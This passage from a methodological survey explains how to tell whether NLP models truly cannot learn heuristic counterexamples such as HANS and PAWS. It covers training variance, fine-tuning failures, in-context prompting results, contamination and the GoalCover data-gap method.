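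They trained six kinds of network on 500,000 pairs that met the fairness condition with as little redundancy as possible. The training data included the relation between each pair of matching phrases as well as the final label. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals for the test scores. Guessing would score 33%, and the simple learner that memorises each function scored 100%.

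| Model | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (CBoW) | 88.0 | 54.0 ± 0.3 |
| Tree network, one tree per sentence | 67.0 | 53.7 ± 8.4 |
| LSTM, one vector per sentence | 98.4 | 52.5 ± 2.8 |
| LSTM with attention | 73.7 | 47.3 ± 1.0 |
| Tree network over both sentences | 99.7 | 80.2 ± 7.7 |
| The same, with a more complex composition function | 99.9 | 90.3 ± 2.7 |

The four standard models fell 46 to 53 points short of a perfect score. The two specialised models, which combine the premise and hypothesis phrase by phrase in a single tree, fell short by 20 and 10. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues concluded that the standard models' architecture was the problem. Three of them compress each sentence into one vector before comparing the two sentences, and the fourth can align words but cannot build up the comparison step by step. Increasing the vectors from 100 to 200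 dimensions made almost no difference.

The training scores suggest that "architecture" covers several different failures here. The LSTM without attention learned 98% of the training pairs but did not generalise from them. The LSTM with attention and the ordinary tree network did not fit the training data, so part of their failure may come from optimisation. The search over learning rates and other settings ran each setting for only three epochs, which could have ruled out settings that learn slowly. CBoW also failed to memorise the training data, and Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues attribute this to its ignoring word order, as DA does.

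They also made the task easier by adding training pairs that repeated more of the information needed for the test. The specialised models soon reached 100%. The standard models other than CBoW did well only when the training set had become so redundant that memorising it was almost enough. These models could apparently represent many of the right answers but did not learn the general rule from a minimal fair training set. This is a limitation of the learner, but a weaker one than the limitation proved for DA.

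Inoculation experiments rarely have a comparable guarantee about their data. BERT, for instance, failed across number ranges after training that left out much of what it would need to compare the new numbers. Nobody can list every intermediate function for natural language, but researchers can use a practical substitute and show that another model learns the phenomenon from the same examples. In the HANS augmentation experiment, the other three models succeeded, so the added examples contained enough information and DA's failure cannot be due to a shortage of data.

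### Too few examples, or too little training

Even when the examples are of the right kind, there may be too few of them. In experiments by Min and colleagues, BERT scored close to chance on pairs with subject and object exchanged when it was given 101 inverted sentences, but perfectly when it was given 405. If scores are still rising at the largest sample size, they therefore can't show that the model is unable to learn something. Scores that have levelled off are better evidence, but the number experiments by Jha and colleagues showed that a network may need thousands of counterexamples before it improves on all kinds of test input.

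A low learning rate can produce the same pattern as a model that cannot adapt, because neither score changes if the weights hardly move. Richardson and colleagues found that all their models were sensitive to the learning rate. Small samples make this worse, since one pass through 100 examples in batches of 20 gives only five updates.

A simple check is to measure accuracy on the challenge examples used for training. If the model still gets most of them wrong, it has not learned them in this run, and its test score cannot be used to judge whether it could generalise from them. If it gets them right but fails on new ones, it has memorised them or learned a rule that is too narrow. These two failures need different follow-up experiments, and a test score alone does not distinguish them.

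The stopping rule can also hide adaptation. Liu and colleagues' rule depends on the original development score, which is unlikely to improve during training on challenge examples alone. A run may therefore slow down and stop just as the model begins to adapt. In the example with 100 challenge examples, their limit of five epochs without improvement amounts to 25 updates. If the researcher then keeps the version with the best original score, it may be the one that changed least.

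Liu and colleagues tried a wide range of learning rates, so undertraining is a less likely explanation of their flat results on spelling errors and length mismatch. A researcher claiming that a model cannot adapt should still run some of the training for longer, record the challenge and original scores after every epoch, and use a separate set of challenge examples to choose when to stop. If the challenge score rises while the original score falls, the model has adapted but lost some of its performance on the original data.

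### Variation between runs

A single failed run may also be due to chance. The 100 BERT models that McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned with different random seeds behaved very similarly on MNLI itself. On average, two models agreed on 93.1% of the development examples. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on 526.

The next table shows how far apart the same models were on some of the HANS counterexamples, in percent.

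| HANS pairs, all non-entailed | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object exchanged | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Prepositional phrases | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clauses | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Conjunctions | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passives | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| "The managers near the scientist shouted" / "The scientist shouted" | 0 | 35 | 12 | 7 |
| "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" / "The senators ran" | 14 | 70 | 41 | 12 |
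| "The managers heard the secretary resigned" / "The managers heard the secretary" | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Accuracy on the lexical overlap counterexamples as a whole ranged from 5% to 55% across runs. Depending on the run, a researcher could have concluded that BERT had no grasp of prepositional phrases or that it handled them fairly well. McCoy, Min and Linzen expected even more variation if the pretraining also differed between runs.

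All 100 runs failed on the passives, so chance is a poor explanation. Yet BERT mastered them once its training set included HANS-like examples. Repeated runs can show that a failure is reliable under the same training conditions, but different data may still remove it.

We can estimate how many runs are enough to rule out bad luck. If a fraction p of runs would succeed, the probability that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1, five runs would all fail 59% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to bring that probability below 5%. McCoy, Min and Linzen describe an example of rare success, in which Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 recurrent networks to apply lookup tables one after another. Most failed on new combinations, but a few generalised well, which shows that the architecture can represent a good solution.

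Larger models may need more repeated fine-tuning runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on a paraphrase dataset. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for the base model and 2.24 for the large one. Without the variation that comes from the particular examples in the test set, the estimates were 0.21 and 2.08, so the large model varied about ten times as much. Someone comparing one run of each model could easily mistake this variation for an effect of size.

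Inoculation results also vary with both the starting model and the further training. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* describes successful and unsuccessful BERT runs as lying in separate basins. If they do, a short run with small updates may never leave the basin where it began. Inoculating several models that were fine-tuned separately on MNLI is therefore better than reshuffling the challenge examples for just one.

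### Training examples that models fail to learn

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, looked for the causes of failure in larger language models one training example at a time. After the training loss had stopped falling, they tested the models on the same examples used to fine-tune them. They turned each written answer into a multiple-choice question and sampled five responses. They counted an example as unlearned if fewer than 20% of the responses were right, which with five samples means none. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of the training examples were unlearned.

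They proposed five causes. For each, they used a test to identify the affected examples and a training change that should help if the diagnosis was right. The gains in the table are in percentage points, for Qwen and LLaMA models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Cause | How to identify it | Change in training | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pretrained model lacks knowledge the example depends on | Before fine-tuning, the model repeatedly fails questions about the underlying facts | More pretraining on text about those facts, then the same fine-tuning | 9.4 to 14.1 |
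| The example contradicts what the model learned in pretraining | Before fine-tuning, the model is confident in a wrong answer | More pretraining on verified text | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| Training examples contradict one another | Very similar inputs have incompatible answers | Remove wrong examples and keep conflicting ones in separate batches | 2.5 to 2.9 |
| Later examples overwrite earlier ones | Accuracy on a dataset depends on whether it came early or late | Shuffle the data and repeat examples from datasets whose scores fall | 1.2 to 1.5 |
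| The model has not trained for long enough | Accuracy improves with more passes | Add passes until the validation loss rises | 1.8 to 1.9 |

The first cause is the closest to a model limitation. Longer fine-tuning brought only marginal gains in this case, while more pretraining brought much larger ones. This suggests that the problem was in the pretrained weights and not the architecture, since the same architecture did better after more pretraining on the relevant text. This cause resembles the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis that Min and colleagues tested with BERT, though it concerns facts and not syntax.

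The study separates the causes less cleanly than the table might suggest. The pipeline applies its tests one after another, and an example could pass several of them. The first two causes also have the same remedy, so we cannot tell from an improvement which of them was responsible. Most of the reported gains are in accuracy over a whole dataset or benchmark, so the examples flagged as unlearned may not be the ones that improved. Still, the method of Xue and colleagues has an advantage over an inoculation result alone, because each explanation leads to a different experiment.

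None of the five causes is that the architecture can't learn an example. If one stayed unlearned after all five changes, the architecture might be unable to learn it, but the failure could also have a sixth cause that nobody had tested.

### What to vary before claiming a limitation

The same approach works for a failure on a challenge set. A researcher changes one condition at a time, and if the model succeeds under the new condition, that shows what caused the original failure.

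| What to change | What a success would mean |
|---|---|
| Number and variety of challenge examples | The first sample was too small or left something out |
| Random seed and starting model | The first run was unlucky |
| Learning rate, length of training and stopping rule | The training procedure was at fault |
| Pretraining, with the same architecture | The original pretrained weights were at fault |
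| Model size | The smaller model lacked capacity, or got less from the same pretraining |
| Architecture, with the same examples | The examples were sufficient, and the first learner could not use them |

The changes interact, so trying each one from a single starting point is not enough. For example, a larger sample may need a different learning rate. Every comparison also needs several seeds. A positive control helps too. If the same procedure quickly teaches the model a different phenomenon from a similar number of examples, a general lack of training is less likely to explain the failure.

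If a model still fails with more examples, other seeds and a wide range of training settings, while another model learns from the same data, we can say that the first model does not learn the phenomenon under the conditions tested. To attribute the failure to its pretrained weights, we need to show that the same architecture succeeds with different pretraining. Comparing BERT with ESIM can't show this because they differ in both architecture and pretraining. A larger BERT differs in both capacity and weights, so its success would show that the failure does not extend to the whole model family, but would not identify the exact cause.

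Failed training runs alone do not show that an architecture cannot represent the rule. The best evidence is a pair of inputs that require different labels but that the model must treat identically, as DA does when two hypotheses differ only in word order. Such pairs can arise from how a model reads its input as well as from how it combines words. The original DA assigned every unfamiliar word to one of 100 random vectors, so it could not distinguish two misspellings that shared a vector, whatever it learned afterwards. This argument does not apply to a model that reads letters, like the second version of ESIM, so its failure on misspellings shows only that the training runs Liu and colleagues tried did not teach it to handle them.

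## Counterexamples in large generative models

For a model fine-tuned on MNLI, researchers can count the counterexamples in the training set. They can't do this for most large generative models, which are pretrained on enormous amounts of text. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) note in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* that developers often train these models on "an opaque mix of data". When such a model gets a HANS pair wrong, its training data may have contained no similar pairs or thousands of them.

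Fine-tuning on counterexamples can still show that the model is able to produce the right labels. But an improvement no longer shows that the earlier data lacked such examples, because the model may have seen many and learned little from them.

### Test sets in the training data

The opposite problem is contamination, where test examples appear in the training data. HANS and PAWS have been public since 2019, along with their labels, so a model may have memorised some of the answers.

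Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, could not rule out contamination in a different set of grammar tests that they used. They asked OpenAI's GPT models whether that set was in their training data, and the models did not say that it was. Google's chatbot Bard, which was not part of the experiments, said that HANS was in its training data. Neither answer is strong evidence, because a chatbot can give such an answer without any record of its training data.

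GPT-4 got 36% of the HANS counterexamples wrong in the same study, so it was not reproducing memorised labels for those, though it could have memorised some or all of the rest. We can't make this argument about a model that scores close to 100%. Testing such a model on new templates would rule out recall of the exact pairs, but the model might still know the sentence types from the many papers that discuss HANS.

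### Counterexamples in the prompt

A researcher can also show a generative model counterexamples without training it. In in-context learning, the prompt contains a few labelled examples followed by a new case, and the model's weights stay the same. (Inoculation prompting, by contrast, changes the prompts used during training.)

If the model then labels new cases correctly, its existing weights were enough to do so with the help of those examples. This is more direct evidence of an existing ability than success after fine-tuning, which may have taught the model something new. The model can still pick up a shortcut from the prompt, such as reversing all its answers, so the test needs the same controls as before. A failure shows less, because a prompt usually holds only a few examples and the model may have misread the task.

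She and her colleagues used prompts as well as fine-tuning on ScoNe, their challenge set for negation. They tested InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, with six prompt formats, each in one version without examples and one with a few. The sample prompts they published for five of the formats contain four examples each, all counterexamples to the rule "ignore negation".

The table gives accuracy in percent on the two kinds of pair where ignoring negation gives the wrong label. Guessing would score 50%.

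| Way of asking | One negation, no examples | One negation, with examples | Extra negation elsewhere, no examples | Extra negation elsewhere, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it true that if ..., then ...?" | 52 | 34 | 44 | 34 |
| "Assume that .... Is it then definitely true that ...?" | 62 | 51 | 42 | 40 |
| "If ..., then .... Is this true?" | 66 | 36 | 47 | 37 |
| Premise, then "Yes, No, or Maybe?" | 44 | 36 | 45 | 28 |
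| Premise, hypothesis and a blank label | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Explain the reasoning, then answer | 52 | 69 | 46 | 43 |

The examples mostly made InstructGPT worse on these pairs. The reasoning prompt with examples had the best overall score, 82%. But a model that ignored negation would score about 67%, because negation doesn't change the label in four of the six kinds of pair.

DeBERTa had solved the same challenge set after fine-tuning, but it was a different model and had trained on thousands of examples, so the comparison doesn't show that prompting is weaker in general.

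She and colleagues then tested negation in a more familiar kind of text. They wrote 74 sets of three unfinished stories and asked InstructGPT to continue them. In one story, Glen is not a fan of learning math and finds out that his new school requires a calculus course. A sensible continuation has to reflect both the "not" and the fact that calculus is a kind of math. The researchers judged the continuations themselves and found 92% coherent with no examples in the prompt and 95% with four.

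They concluded that InstructGPT could reason about negation but struggled when the problem was posed as an NLI question. The stories are probably easier, because the model might be able to continue Glen's story just from a general association between "not a fan" and disappointment. Still, the result shows that failure on the NLI prompts was weak evidence that the model could not handle negation at all.

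### The mix of examples

*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when all the examples in a prompt support a heuristic, or all contradict it. The test used WinoBias, which asks whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about people with various occupations. The heuristic is to follow gender stereotypes, such as by linking "she" to a secretary. In the harder half of WinoBias, grammar alone does not determine the answer, so the model needs knowledge of the world.

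Each prompt contained 16 examples. The balanced prompt had four confirming and four challenging examples from each half of WinoBias. In the other two prompts in the table, all 16 came from the harder half. The table shows percent accuracy on the harder half.

| Examples in the prompt | Test sentences that confirm the stereotype | Test sentences that challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| All confirm the stereotype | 93.4 | 42.4 |
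| All challenge it | 50.8 | 80.8 |
| Balanced | 89.2 | 81.1 |

A prompt containing only counterexamples mostly reversed the heuristic. The balanced prompt did just as well on the sentences that challenge the stereotype and far better on the others. Fine-tuning BERT on one-sided passives had caused a similar reversal.

The order of the training examples also mattered. With the same kinds of examples, the gap between the two groups of test sentences was 8 points when the examples were shuffled, but 21 points when the challenging ones came last. A researcher who tried only the second order would have thought the model depended much more on the stereotype.

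### Results on HANS and PAWS

In most experiments with HANS, the prompt contains ordinary NLI examples and no counterexamples. Si and colleagues chose 16 examples at random from MNLI, and Mueller and colleagues used eight. By the higher count, MNLI has 727 lexical overlap counterexamples, so 16 random pairs would include one only about 3% of the time. These experiments therefore test what the model learned in its earlier training, much like testing BERT after fine-tuning on MNLI alone.

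Si and colleagues tested code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 with additional training on code. It scored 75.3% on HANS, slightly below RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on MNLI. They emphasised how small the drop was from its score of 77.6% on MNLI. However, MNLI has three labels and HANS has two, so random guessing would score about 17 points higher on HANS.

The model's accuracy varied a lot between the heuristics:

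| HANS pairs | Entailed | Not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 87.9 | 96.9 |
| Subsequence | 84.0 | 53.7 |
| Constituent | 87.2 | 42.2 |

It had largely overcome the lexical overlap heuristic but still often followed the other two. Si and colleagues thought the remaining bias most likely came from pretraining but did not test this.

On PAWS, the same model scored 73.7% with 16 examples from QQP, while BERT and RoBERTa had scored about 40%. With four examples it scored 80.5% on PAWS, but its QQP accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 83.5% with 16. The additional QQP examples may have strengthened the word-overlap heuristic, since most QQP pairs with the same words are paraphrases. Or they may just have made the model more likely to answer "paraphrase", which is usually wrong on PAWS-QQP.

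Mueller and colleagues tested ten models on 600 HANS pairs, 100 for each combination of heuristic and label. They also tried chain-of-thought prompts, in which the examples include written reasoning steps, here describing the grammatical structure of the sentences. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the models.

| Model | Entailed | Not entailed | Entailed, with reasoning | Not entailed, with reasoning |
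|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 92 | 81 | 97 | 59 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72 | 91 | 97 | 57 |
| text-davinci-003 | 97 | 70 | 100 | 48 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 64 | 97 | 58 |
| PaLM | 98 | 60 | 99 | 55 |
| Llama 2 | 94 | 68 | 98 | 51 |

The written reasoning lowered all six models' accuracy on the counterexamples. For five of them, accuracy on the entailed pairs rose, so part of the change was a greater tendency to answer "entailment". The average over both labels fell for all six, so any gains on the entailed pairs did not make up for the losses on the counterexamples.

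Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, report results for more recent models. They put eight examples in each prompt, taken from SNLI when testing on HANS and from QQP when testing on PAWS. They compared plain prompts with prompts that gave an explanation for every possible label of each example before the correct label. With the second kind of prompt, the model also had to explain every possible label for the test pair before choosing one. GPT-4o wrote the explanations in the prompts for all five models.

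The table gives accuracy, averaged over four random selections of examples and test pairs and rounded to whole percentages. The first number in each cell is for plain prompts and the second is for prompts with explanations.

| Model | HANS | PAWS | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88 / 89 | 65 / 71 | 84 / 79 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 87 / 88 | 65 / 70 | 83 / 81 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 73 / 85 | 58 / 66 | 81 / 82 |
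| Phi-4-14B | 81 / 84 | 69 / 76 | 81 / 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 75 / 82 | 49 / 42 | 74 / 74 |

A different prompt cut Gemini-2.0-Flash's error rate on HANS from about 27% to 15%, although the prompt contained only SNLI examples and the model's weights did not change. The model must already have had most of what it needed to answer those extra questions correctly, so a researcher who had seen only its result with the plain prompt would have underestimated it.

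PAWS was harder for every model. Honda and Oka's use of QQP examples suggests that they used the version of PAWS made from Quora questions. If so, no model with plain prompts clearly beat the score of about 69% that a model would get by never answering "paraphrase". Some of the gains from explanations are also hard to interpret. Phi-4 gained about 6 points on PAWS but lost about 10 on QQP, as we would expect if it had become less likely to answer "paraphrase" on both.

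Honda and Oka also tried choosing examples for each test pair by searching up to 44,000 labelled pairs for a varied set of similar ones. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on PAWS to 72% without lowering its QQP score. The search may have found the rare QQP pairs that share many words but differ in meaning, although the experiment does not show which examples raised accuracy.

These models all date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have replaced them. We can't infer from the old scores whether current models still follow the same heuristics, and high scores from current models would raise the contamination problem again.

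### Why one failure is not enough

Argyle and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper for social scientists, but it addresses the same diagnostic problem. They argue that a single success is enough to show that a model may have an ability, whereas a single failure does not show that it lacks one. They list four possible causes of a failure and suggest a different response to each:

| Possible cause | What to try |
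|---|---|
| The task is beyond any language model | A different kind of tool |
| The task is beyond this particular model | Other models, of different sizes and from different developers |
| Later training to make the model helpful and harmless interferes | A different prompt, another model or fine-tuning |
| The prompt does not bring out the ability | Further work on the prompt |

When a large generative model fails at a task, a researcher can make two mistakes. One is to take a bad prompt as proof of a general inability, and the other is to keep rewriting prompts for a model that can't do the task. Before claiming a general inability, the researcher has to rule out other explanations, such as a bad prompt.

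HANS scores depend heavily on the prompt. Given ordinary MNLI examples, code-davinci-002 got 64% of the counterexamples right in a study by Si and colleagues but 81% in one by Mueller and colleagues. When Mueller and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for reasoning, it scored 8% on entailed pairs and 9% on the others. Guessing would give 50%, so the model probably failed to produce a usable label most of the time, and we can learn very little about its grasp of syntax from these scores.

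The change was even larger on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Some of its questions can't be answered from the information given, and the right response is to say so. When given eight examples that answered such questions according to the stereotype, GPT-3 got 2.6% of them right. Si and colleagues added an instruction to treat people equally and to choose "unknown" when information was missing. Accuracy rose to 96.6%, so the model could evidently give that answer already.

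But accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 97.3% to 51.5%, because the instruction made GPT-3 choose "unknown" too often. With a balanced set of examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 96.8% on the unanswerable questions and 76.0% on the answerable ones, which is better evidence that it could tell the two kinds apart. As with fine-tuning, a test of exposure to counterexamples has to include cases where the heuristic is right.

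Later training is harder to isolate as a cause. The developer made text-davinci-002 by fine-tuning code-davinci-002 on instructions and human-labelled examples. It was 10 points more accurate than code-davinci-002 on HANS counterexamples but 20 points less accurate on entailed pairs. The later training seems mainly to have made it less likely to answer "entailment". We can see this only because Mueller and colleagues reported accuracy separately for the two labels.

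One success is also not always enough, because a correct answer to a two-label question can be a guess, and a high score can come from contamination or a shortcut. Success is enough when it is repeated on new cases that a simpler rule would get wrong.

Failures are harder to follow up in closed models. OpenAI withdrew a model while Mueller and colleagues were still using it, so they had to apply for special access to finish their work. Argyle and colleagues recommend recording the exact model, the date, the settings and the full prompt, so that others can at least see what failed.

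Fine-tuning can help when prompts have not worked, if the researcher has access to it. Evaluators sometimes use it this way when testing what AI systems can do. If a small amount of training improves performance a lot, they infer that the model probably already had most of the ability and was not using it.

### Looking for gaps before training

Even when the pretraining data is secret, the people who fine-tune a model can inspect their own dataset. Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data*, introduced GoalCover, a method for finding gaps in a dataset before training on it:

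1. A language model asks the user about the purpose of the training and divides it into specific subgoals. For a medical assistant, one subgoal might be expertise in cardiology.
2. Another language model, the judge, gives each training example a score from 0 to 1 for how well it supports each subgoal, with a short explanation.
3. The method averages the scores for each subgoal. Where the average is low, a language model reads the explanations and summarises what is missing.
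4. It then recommends new data to collect or generate.

To check whether the scores respond to real gaps, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues created some by removing examples containing certain keywords from three datasets. They then had the judge score what was left. The table shows the average score for the subgoal that each removal targeted.

| Examples removed | Share of data kept | Score before | Score after |
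|---|---|---|---|
| Bills about money | 25.4% | 0.577 | 0.400 |
| Bills about healthcare | 47.0% | 0.232 | 0.022 |
| Code for machine learning | 96.2% | 0.090 | 0.076 |
| Code for the web | 91.4% | 0.141 | 0.128 |
| Medical questions about the heart | 93.6% | 0.068 | 0.050 |
| Medical questions about drugs | 90.3% | 0.048 | 0.039 |

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report an average fall of 25.6% for the targeted subgoals and 2.1% for the others. The simple average of the six targeted falls is about 32%, so they apparently combined the results in another way. Still, the targeted subgoal had the largest fall in every case.

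These percentages are changes in the judge's scores for the data, not losses in a trained model's accuracy. The experiment shows that the judge can detect when a topic becomes rarer, which is fairly easy when the data is removed using obvious keywords. It does not show how many examples a model needs.

The averages could mislead here because they depend on the share of relevant examples, not their number. When the bills about money were removed, the score for healthcare terminology rose from 0.232 to 0.281, although the dataset had gained no healthcare bills. Similarly, if the judge gave a score of 1 to the 727 lexical overlap counterexamples in MNLI and 0 to every other pair, the average would be 727 / 392,702, or about 0.002. That would suggest an almost complete gap, yet some pretrained models learned a good deal from MNLI's few exceptions and the larger group of pairs with high but incomplete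 overlap.

In a separate experiment, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues trained Qwen-3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, to summarise financial reports, and another language model rated the summaries from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.77 after training on all 9,216 original examples and 4.12 after training on only the 4,375 that GoalCover rated as most relevant.

This useful improvement came from removing examples, so it isn't evidence that the method filled a gap. Adding 2,209 artificial examples aimed at the gaps raised the average only slightly more, to 4.20. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues broke the scores down into ten kinds of report, and on nine of them the selected data alone did at least as well as the selected and artificial data together.

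GoalCover can identify a topic that a dataset hardly covers, but only if the user has listed it as a subgoal. A user who had never heard of the lexical overlap heuristic would probably not list "pairs with the same words but different meanings", and would still need a challenge set to discover the problem. Inspecting a dataset also cannot show whether a particular model would learn from the missing examples. The researcher has to fine-tune the model on those counterexamples to find out.
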